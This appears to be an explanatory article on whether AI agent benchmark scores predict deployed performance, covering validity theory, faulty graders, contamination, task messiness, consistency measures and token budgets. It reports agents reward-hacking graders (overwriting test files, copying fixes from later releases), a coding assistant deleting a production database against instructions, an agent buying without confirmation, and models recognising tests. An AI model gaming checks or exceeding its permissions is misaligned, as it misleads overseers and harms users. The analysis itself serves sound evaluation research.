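# From benchmark to deployment: external validity and stress testing of AI agents

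## What a benchmark score claims about deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed procedure for marking the results. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal such as repairing a program, booking a flight or settling a customer's complaint. A developer runs an agent on dozens or hundreds of these tasks and publishes the share it completed. Readers usually use this score to predict how the agent will perform in deployment. A company considering the agent for its own software repairs or customer service takes a score of 80% to mean that the agent will complete roughly 80% of the tasks it is given there, and a regulator may take good conduct in the test as a sign of good conduct after release.

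This forecast needs what social scientists call external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. AI evaluators have no settled way to establish it. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran to the end of March 2026, that consistent practices for valid evaluation were only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

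### One task, from instruction to score

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long computing jobs, is a useful example of how a benchmark produces a score. Each task has four parts: an instruction in ordinary language, a Docker image (a packaged copy of a computer system, including its files and programs), a configuration file, and a reference solution or simulator for grading.

In a task that asks the agent to reproduce a figure, the evaluator starts the image, a closed copy of a machine that serves as the sandbox. The agent can delete files or crash programs there without affecting any real system. The instruction is the agent's only specification of the task. A language model by itself only produces text, so a layer of software called the scaffold gives it the instruction, then repeatedly runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The scaffold may also give the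 model a memory for notes. The agent lists the files, edits a script, runs it, gets an error and tries something else, continuing for hundreds of steps until it succeeds or time runs out.

Then the grader decides whether the run succeeded. A grader may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code), a database check, another model or a person. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's engineering pages, the agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the sandbox's database. Some tasks also need a customer, often played by another language model called the user simulator. After all the runs, the evaluation software averages the grades to produce the score.

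So the score belongs to a model run in one scaffold, with one time limit and one grader. The scaffold alone matters a good deal. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' benchmark results from a subset of the tasks, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, predictions of the absolute score got worse, while predictions of the rank order stayed good. Rank order is enough for a leaderboard, but a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its refunds needs the absolute score, which is the less stable of the two. The result also doesn't show whether the rank order would stay the same in a workplace.

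### Validity, from psychology to agents

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of people long before it arose with software. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways in which a test can be valid. If an employer has job applicants manipulate blocks, the test has predictive validity if the scores correlate with the applicants' later work. A test has content validity if its items sample the whole range of behaviour that interests the tester. Construct validity matters when the tester wants to measure an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that no single outcome can adequately measure. The tester must then show that the scores relate to other measurements as a theory of anxiety predicts.

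Benchmark authors who say they measure "reasoning" or "tool use" are in that last position. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the vocabulary to language models and adds ecological validity, a test's relevance to real-world settings.

Deployers mostly want predictive validity, which is hard to establish. The procedure in Cronbach and Meehl is to give the test, independently measure the later outcome for the same subjects, and compute the correlation between the two. For agents, each subject is a model in its scaffold, so a study of a dozen agents has only a dozen data points, and developers may have replaced half of those agents by the time the outcomes come in. Even a high correlation would not show that the scores are accurate, because a test can rank agents perfectly and still overstate each agent's performance by 25 percentage points.

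The distinction between internal and external validity comes from research on experiments. Campbell and Stanley (1963) set it out for experiments in schools in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, drawing largely on a paper Campbell published in 1957. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, while external validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect will generalise to. These terms translate fairly directly to agent benchmarks. Populations correspond to tasks and users, settings to the environment, treatments to the model with its scaffold and budget, and measurements to the grader.

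Internal validity comes first, and agent benchmarks sometimes lack it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. It is pointless to ask how far such a pass generalises. Repairing the grader, however, settles only the question of internal validity. Campbell and Stanley held that nobody can ever fully answer the question of external validity, and that features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other. For example, a sandbox makes comparisons fair by giving every agent the same starting conditions, but this removes much of what varies in real use.

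A forecast about deployment also tends to rest on several inferences, each with its own evidence. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes a common chain, in which people infer from a base model's high scores on a broad set of tests that it can reason, then that a product built on it will do professional work, that human reviewers will catch its errors, and that the savings will justify the errors that remain. The evidence for these steps concerns, in turn, benchmark answers, the product's output, the output after review, and the consequences of a policy. The chain can fail even if each study is sound, because what one study measures is not what the next one starts from. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucination because of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later measured hallucination on more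 than 17% of queries.

He grants that older validity theory can accommodate this point. He adds a procedure, which is to check at every join that the object, population, conditions, outcome and period match and, where they don't, to supply separate evidence that bridges the difference.

### The score and the deployment outcome as two averages

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let $t$ be a task, $u$ a user and $e$ the state of the environment when the agent starts. Let $a(t,u,e)$ be the agent's run, meaning everything that it does and leaves behind, and let $g$ be a grader that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The benchmark score is an average over the combinations that the benchmark's authors chose, here called $B$:

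$$S=\mathbb{E}_{(t,u,e)\sim B}\big[\,g_B\big(a_B(t,u,e)\big)\big]$$

The success rate in a workplace $W$ has the same form, with each element replaced by its real counterpart:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{(t,u,e)\sim W}\big[\,g_W\big(a_W(t,u,e)\big)\big]$$

Anyone who reads $S$ as a forecast of $D$ assumes that the replacements make no difference, or that the differences cancel out. The agent also has a subscript, because the deployed version may run in a different scaffold or with a different budget, or may behave differently for other reasons.

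| Element | In a benchmark | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | The authors' selection, often tasks that a program can grade | Whatever work arrives |
| Users | A user simulator, or nobody | People who are vague, change their minds or give up |
| Environment state | The same prepared snapshot for every run | Stale records, half-finished work, outages |
| Grader | Unit tests, a database check, a model | A customer, a manager or a court, sometimes months later |
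| Budget | One limit for all agents | Whatever the deployer will pay, which may be more or less |
| Adversaries | None, unless the test is about attacks | Anyone who gains by misleading the agent |
| Recognition of a test | The model may notice that the setting is artificial | Fewer such signs |

The last row has an old parallel. Campbell and Stanley warned of "reactive arrangements", in which pupils who know they are in an experiment try to work out what the experimenter is after and stop behaving as they normally would in a classroom. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness".

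The grader row leaves out the largest disagreement about what deployment is for. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that the real counterpart of a grader is the change in a person's ability to reach their goals after working with the system, rather than any judgement of the output.

Choosing the agent with the best score creates another difference, even before deployment. Campbell and Stanley show that a group picked for its extreme scores on an imperfect test will, on average, score closer to the mean the next time, even if the group hasn't changed. The agent at the top of a leaderboard got there partly by luck, so its score is probably a little too high, even as an estimate of its performance on fresh tasks of the same kind.

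To combine such errors, Caban proposes multiplying the shares of valid signal that each stage of a test keeps. A test that keeps 70% in its choice of tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its grading keeps at most 42% overall. He presents this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and he could not estimate the grading share for any of the benchmarks he applied it to. The calculation is a fair reason not to judge each stage alone, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error in a score, because those errors have a direction. An easy task mix raises the average and an over-strict grader lowers it, so together they can produce a score that is about right by accident.

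### Coverage and fidelity

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 90% of clean tasks, where the request is complete and the records are in order, and on 40% of messy ones. (The figures are invented.) A benchmark in which 80% of the tasks are clean gives

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.4=0.80.$$

In a workplace where only 30% of the tasks are clean, the same agent succeeds at a rate of

$$0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.4=0.55.$$

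The agent is no worse at any type of task in the second case. The benchmark contains the wrong proportions of tasks, which is an error of coverage, and an evaluator can correct for it without running the agent again. Weighting the success rate for each type of task by that type's share of the real work gives 55%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a deployment-weighted score of this kind beside the usual average, for a small number of standard environments.

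The repair requires information that is often missing, such as the breakdown of the score by task type. If the developer publishes only the 80% average, the agent might have succeeded on all the clean tasks and none of the messy ones, which would mean a 30% success rate in the workplace. It might also have succeeded on 75% of the clean tasks and every messy one, which would mean 92.5%.

The evaluator also needs to know the workplace's mix of tasks. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) define a target deployment distribution from which testers should ideally sample. They extend their method to tests sampled from another distribution, but only when the tester knows how it differs from the target.

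Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, the 20 messy ones now carry 70% of the weight, and the standard error of the estimate rises from about 3.5 percentage points to nearly 8. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) reweights benchmark tasks to see whether a comparison between agents holds up, and includes checks that stop a few tasks from dominating the result. Reweighting covers only task types that the benchmark already contains. If a tenth of the workplace's tasks are of a type that the benchmark lacks, and the rest split as before, the evaluator can conclude only that the success rate lies between 49.5% and 59.5%.

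Existing benchmarks have some gaps of this sort. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. No questions covered self-replication or evasion of human oversight.

A fidelity error occurs when the agent performs differently in the workplace than on the benchmark, on what looks like the same task. Suppose the benchmark's messy tasks were made by deleting fields from tidy records, but the workplace's records contradict one another, and the agent completes only 25% of the messy tasks there. The true rate is then 44.5%, while the reweighted forecast is still 55%. The forecast can also be too low. If a colleague in the workplace answers the agent's questions, and success on messy tasks rises to 60%, the true rate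 is 69%.

With $b_k$ and $w_k$ for the shares of task type $k$ in the benchmark and the workplace, and $s_k$ and $d_k$ for the success rates there, the whole gap splits into two sums:

$$D-S=\underbrace{\sum_k (w_k-b_k)\,s_k}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(d_k-s_k)}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

In the contradictory-records case, coverage accounts for 25 of the 35.5 points the agent loses, and fidelity accounts for the other 10.5. An evaluator can compute the first sum from benchmark results and a survey of the work. The second sum contains $d_k$, which evaluators can learn only by observing the agent under real conditions or a much better imitation of them.

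The boundary between gaps in coverage and fidelity error depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the tasks. Had the evaluator distinguished "missing fields" from "contradictory fields" at the start, part of the fidelity error would have shown up as a gap in coverage, which new test tasks could have filled. That is a reason to look closely at individual failures. But finer sorting can't capture some differences (a real attacker, a real customer, a model that can tell the test from the job), because they belong to the setting and not to any type of task.

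### Stress tests and four positions

Evaluators try to measure what a benchmark score leaves out by using stress tests, which put an agent under harder, stranger or more hostile conditions than ordinary use to find failures. These tests range from closed simulations of deployment to observation of agents in actual deployment.

Sandboxed red-teaming keeps the imitation environment and adds an adversary. NAAIMES defines red-team testing as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities. These tests show that a failure is possible and what it takes to cause it, but the failure rate they find does not estimate $D$, because the testers choose how often and how cleverly to attack.

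Deployment simulations address the coverage problem by replaying the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model, so the task mix comes from users rather than benchmark designers. Evaluators must still decide when to stop testing. Li and colleagues treat this like the ecologist's problem of estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 sessions have produced 12 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the estimated chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 1.2%. Ordinary statistical guarantees fail if a developer keeps checking this figure and stops when it looks good enough, so Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, it was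 tighter than simpler Good-Turing bounds. However, the bound covers how often new failures occur, and a developer may care far more about how severe they are. It also assumes that usage after release resembles usage during testing.

Open-world evaluations give an agent one long, real task, often on live services, and rely on a close reading of the logs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) places them at the far end of a scale that starts with single questions and moves through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only outcomes, and agent benchmarks with log analysis. Its examples include the small office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run, with real customers and real money. Pilots overlap with open-world evaluations, but an organisation runs a pilot to learn from a limited set of real users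 or stakes before a wider release. Monitoring after release observes $D$ itself, but the failures it finds have already affected someone.

Methods further along this range generally have higher fidelity but less experimental control. A benchmark can repeat the same task a hundred times for twenty agents, while an open-world run happens once or a few times. Kapoor and colleagues concede that results can vary more between runs than between agents. No method on the list is good at everything a forecast needs, and researchers disagree about which weakness to accept.

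Some think benchmarks overstate deployed performance, since their tasks are cleaner than real work, easier to train for and easier to grade. Others worry more that benchmarks understate what agents can do, because small budgets and incidental obstacles stop runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Advocates of replay think the best way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to run it on requests users made to earlier models. Advocates of staged trials think only real users with something at stake can supply the missing evidence, and would widen an agent's access step by step as that evidence comes in.

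## The case that benchmarks overstate deployed performance

People who hold this view often begin with failures in deployment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists three. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. According to the paper, each system had looked capable in internal assessments.

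Three incidents can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well, so the case rests mainly on how benchmark scores are produced. Its best-known advocates include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton and Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois. They and others argue that developers can train for benchmark tasks, that graders pass bad work, that the tasks are cleaner than real ones, and that an average success rate hides erratic behaviour.

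### Training for the test

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires an instruction, an environment and a grader, which are also the three parts of a benchmark task. Anyone who can specify a task precisely enough to grade it can therefore also train a model on it, or on thousands of similar tasks.

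The simplest problem is contamination, in which the benchmark's own tasks or answers end up in the training data. This improves the agent's performance on those tasks without helping it with new ones. To limit contamination, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) published only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, and they plan to replace the public tasks periodically from the private pool. However, outsiders can't check the private tasks' graders for mistakes.

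Agents can also find answers during the test. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, a collection of leaderboards, excludes five tasks from its scores for Senior SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, because agents kept exploiting shortcuts such as copying fixes from newer releases of the same packages. A company's own software has no later release to copy from, though a programmer might sensibly copy a fix where one exists.

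Keeping a benchmark's tasks private does little to stop a developer from training an agent on many similar environments, with similar code, the same tools and the same style of unit test. The agent does get better at such tasks, so this isn't cheating, and a search for leaked answers will find nothing. The score is misleading only when someone treats it as evidence of how well the agent does work that no program can grade, such as deciding whether a feature is worth building.

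It is hard to tell from scores how much of this has happened. Sun and colleagues found that two frontier models had similar profiles across professional fields, with mean scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and below 25% in education. They conjecture that the pattern is partly due to training that includes far more tasks close to programming than specialised professional ones.

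They also see the mechanism as a reason for hope. They argue that once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, progress tends to speed up and deployment often follows, as happened in computer vision after ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. If so, training for a test does no harm as long as the test is close enough to the work. The main disagreement is over how far an ability learned on gradable tasks carries over to other tasks, and scores can rise whether it carries over well or poorly.

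*APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Experienced professionals would expect each task to take one to two hours. The best agent scored 24.0% when the benchmark came out in January 2026. Mercor, the company behind it, later announced a score of 49.6% in *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. Agents may have become twice as good at this kind of professional work, or developers may have trained on very similar tasks, since anyone can download the benchmark's tasks. Probably both happened to some extent.

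### Graders that pass bad work

Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a conference talk, said that agents are "incredibly good at reward hacking benchmarks", which means getting the grader's approval without doing the task. He is one of the authors of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, built from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks and the known problems with them. The checklist rests on two conditions:

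$$\text{agent has the ability}\;\overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\;\text{agent completes the task}\;\overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\;\text{grader returns a pass}$$

Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Both conditions can fail in either direction. An agent may succeed through a shortcut without having the ability, or have the ability and fail because a website is broken. Similarly, incomplete unit tests can pass faulty code, and a strict text comparison can fail a correct answer because its wording is unexpected.

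Most of the checklist is practical. To protect task validity, benchmark authors should clear data left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and write an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. They should also investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. The checks on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A grader that looks for a phrase in the agent's answer must handle the word "not" correctly and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A database check must cover records that the agent should have left alone. If a language model does the grading, the authors need evidence that its grades agree with people's. A third part covers what authors should disclose when they can't fix a problem.

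Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. The table combines some of their examples with others from *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on Kang's blog, ddkang.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An empty reply passes tasks in which the agent should refuse a request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
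| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Randomly generated test inputs miss bugs | Overstates correctness by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" where the answer was 63 minutes | Misstates performance by 1.6 to 5.2 points |
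| OSWorld (use of a desktop computer) | The grader relies on outdated web pages | Understates performance by 28 points |

Some τ-bench tasks ask for something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing also passes these tasks. In the result, which Caban also cites, this do-nothing agent scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses deserves to pass. The flaw inflates a real agent's score only when the agent misunderstands the request and happens to leave the database alone, so it doesn't add 38 points to every agent's score.

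Small grading errors can change how agents rank on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real bugs in open-source software. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents could pass the unit tests with incorrect code on 5.2% of the tasks. Strengthening the tests changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, the figures were 7.7% of the tasks and 41% of the ranked agents. Leading agents have such similar scores that a few wrong passes can reorder them, so these errors matter more to a buyer choosing between two leading agents than to one who wants a rough idea of how good either is. Passing sound tests may still not be enough for deployment. In a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, project maintainers said they would reject many of the patches that had passed the tests.

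Later work found grading faults that are harder to see. To grade a run, τ-bench resets its database, carries out a reference solution and records the result for comparison. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the grader never restores the agent's version of the database. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't check the database again. Chen's evaluation software, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution. Across 4,320 runs, the recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. Running a well-known benchmark in new software can therefore badly inflate its scores, even when the tasks are unchanged.

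Deployed services usually have no reference solution, so they often ask a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent did its job. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's database check on only 56.2% of runs. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the information it received. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

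A simple rule, which compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred, caught all 11 without using a model. But the rule requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change, and a live service rarely has that information. A company that relies on a model judge may therefore not notice that its agent is doing worse than the company expected from the benchmark.

Benchmark authors can repair some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark designed with the checklist in mind. Its authors closed shortcuts that a pilot study exposed, and a separate agent now computes every score on data that the tested agent can't see. The benchmark still lacks a baseline from human researchers.

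### Cleaner tasks than real work

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, and even perfect grading would not fix this. METR examined the effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), scoring its tasks, mostly in software, on 16 "messiness" factors common in real work. These included whether the environment changes while the agent is working, whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the agent must coordinate with others in real time, and whether it must find out for itself what counts as success.

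In METR's study, agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. If real work follows the same pattern, benchmarks overstate how well agents perform at a given time but give a fair idea of how fast they are improving. Agents would then master a messy task later than a clean one of the same length. However, most of METR's tasks were at the clean end of the scale, so the trend may not extend to the messiest jobs. The agents in the study are also long out of date.

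*Agents' Last Exam* takes its tasks from professional work. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from brain imaging to legal fees, and many need specialist software. The agent works on a virtual machine, and a script usually compares the agent's output with the expert's result.

In the June 2026 results, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, came first with full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of about 100 tasks for agents that work through text commands. Sun and colleagues selected 105 of their own tasks that an agent can also attempt through text commands, and it scored 23.3% on these. They say their tasks are much harder and take longer, so the drop of nearly 59 points reflects difficulty and length as well as realism. Even so, the 82% is not a sound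 estimate of the agent's success rate on command-line work in general.

Sun and colleagues also examined why one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, failed. In about three quarters of its failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which they attributed to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents tended to write improvised scripts where a professional would use the proper program. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents seldom used it.

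Scores have since risen quickly. In July, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from Berkeley RDI, the research centre that co-leads the project, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.6%. The last leaderboard for the first version, on the *Agents' Last Exam* page of Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, has Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%. On a revised version with 122 public tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November 2026 with 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Because the tasks changed, this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

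The pass rate counts only perfect runs. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%, which implies its failed runs averaged about 58% of the available marks. How useful a failed run is depends on whether someone can finish the job with little work, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

A score of 45.9% could still overstate performance on professional work. The tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them. Sun and colleagues also accept only tasks with checkable results. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, but accept one to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Professionals spend part of their time deciding what to make, and this rule excludes most of that work from the benchmark.

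### Averages that hide inconsistency

Two agents with the same average score can behave very differently when they repeat a task. A measure introduced with τ-bench, called pass^k, brings this out. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If there are $T$ tasks, the attempts are independent, and $p_t$ is the chance of success on one attempt at task $t$, then

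$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it rises with $k$, while pass^k falls or stays the same. To estimate $p_t^{\,k}$, an evaluator runs each task $n \ge k$ times, counts $c$ successes, and computes $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

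| Measure | 90% chance on every task | Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 90% |

If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a deployer can learn which they are and give them to a person. An erratic agent may fail at any task, including one it did correctly yesterday, so someone has to check everything it does. If checking is easy, however, the erratic agent may be the better choice, because it can try again until it succeeds. A programmer with good unit tests can use an agent this way, but trying again doesn't undo a refund sent to the wrong account.

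Inconsistency doesn't make the average itself wrong. Both agents would complete 90% of the same mix of tasks in deployment, as the benchmark predicts. But people overstate an agent's performance when they conclude from the 90% that it can work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

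They measured consistency and several other aspects of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made the tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

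Over those two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, it had become no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, which deployers need to decide which results to check. The latest models broke the rules on τ-bench much less often, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

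These results come from two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and from models that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since overtaken. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure also makes progress look slower than it is in some cases. For each task they compute $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it on half its attempts has become more useful, but its consistency score drops from 1 to 0. Such improvements may explain part of the flat trend on GAIA.

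Models are also inconsistent on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every attempt at every variant in a group. These were single questions without tools, so the errors can't come from a scaffold. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in earlier trials. Their results therefore show that the weakness exists but provide little evidence of how often users run into it.

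### Faults that lower scores, and rankings that survive them

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that faulty tests also reject correct work. The clearest example in the checklist study is OSWorld, whose grader marked correct actions as wrong because it looked for a page element that the website had since removed. Im cites AgentRewardBench, a study of 1,302 web agent runs in which rule-based graders reported fewer successes than human experts did.

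The best evidence for this reply comes from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they compared the full set with the clean one, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean set across the board. The agents also looked better calibrated, since confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Although an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the benchmark, the real agents in this study scored, on balance, lower than they should have. Faulty graders are a good reason to distrust a score, but they don't show that it is too high. The claim of overstatement has to rest more on the arguments about training and messy work.

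The two groups also recommend different remedies. Zhu and colleagues want benchmark authors to freeze the environment on release, which would have prevented the OSWorld error. Rabanser and colleagues want environments that vary, because the databases and tools that deployed agents use keep changing. An evaluator can do both by generating the variations in advance and storing them, so that every agent faces the same changes.

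A more modest defence is that benchmarks may still rank models accurately enough to help a buyer choose between them, even if the scores are too high or too low. Ndzomga's finding that rank order held up better than absolute scores partly supports this. The corrections to SWE-bench and to Chen's results count against it, since both changed the order among the leaders. None of these comparisons checks the rankings against results from deployment.

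A ranking is also less useful to a buyer when the gaps between scores are small. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the 122 tasks in the revised *Agents' Last Exam* and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, a difference of one task. The standard error of each score is about 4.5 percentage points, so their order could easily reverse on a new set of tasks. The 17-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, which passed 26.2%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

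## The case that benchmarks understate what agents can do

An agent may fail a benchmark task because it can't do it, or because it ran out of budget just before finishing, met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), or needed a software package that wasn't installed. The score is the same in each case. Some evaluators think such obstacles are common enough to make a low score poor evidence of inability.

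Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, have done much of the work behind the view that benchmarks understate what agents can do. Kapoor and Narayanan hold this view too, and they also think benchmarks overstate performance in deployment. Both can be true because they concern different quantities. A company buying an agent wants to know how well it usually does, while a government preparing for cyberattacks wants to know the most an agent could do for someone with money and patience.

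### Token budgets

Evaluators usually limit a run by time, by the number of steps or by tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Developers charge by the token, so a token limit is roughly a spending limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study of multi-step cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues, who found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. With a budget of $b$ tokens, the score is roughly

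$$S(b)=\alpha+\beta\log_{10}b,$$

so each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same $\beta$ points. Going from 5 million tokens to 50 million helps as much as going from 500,000 to 5 million, though it costs ten times as much. An evaluator who stopped at 500,000 tokens would have recorded a much lower score for the same agent.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had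 been saved.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (text commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
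| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

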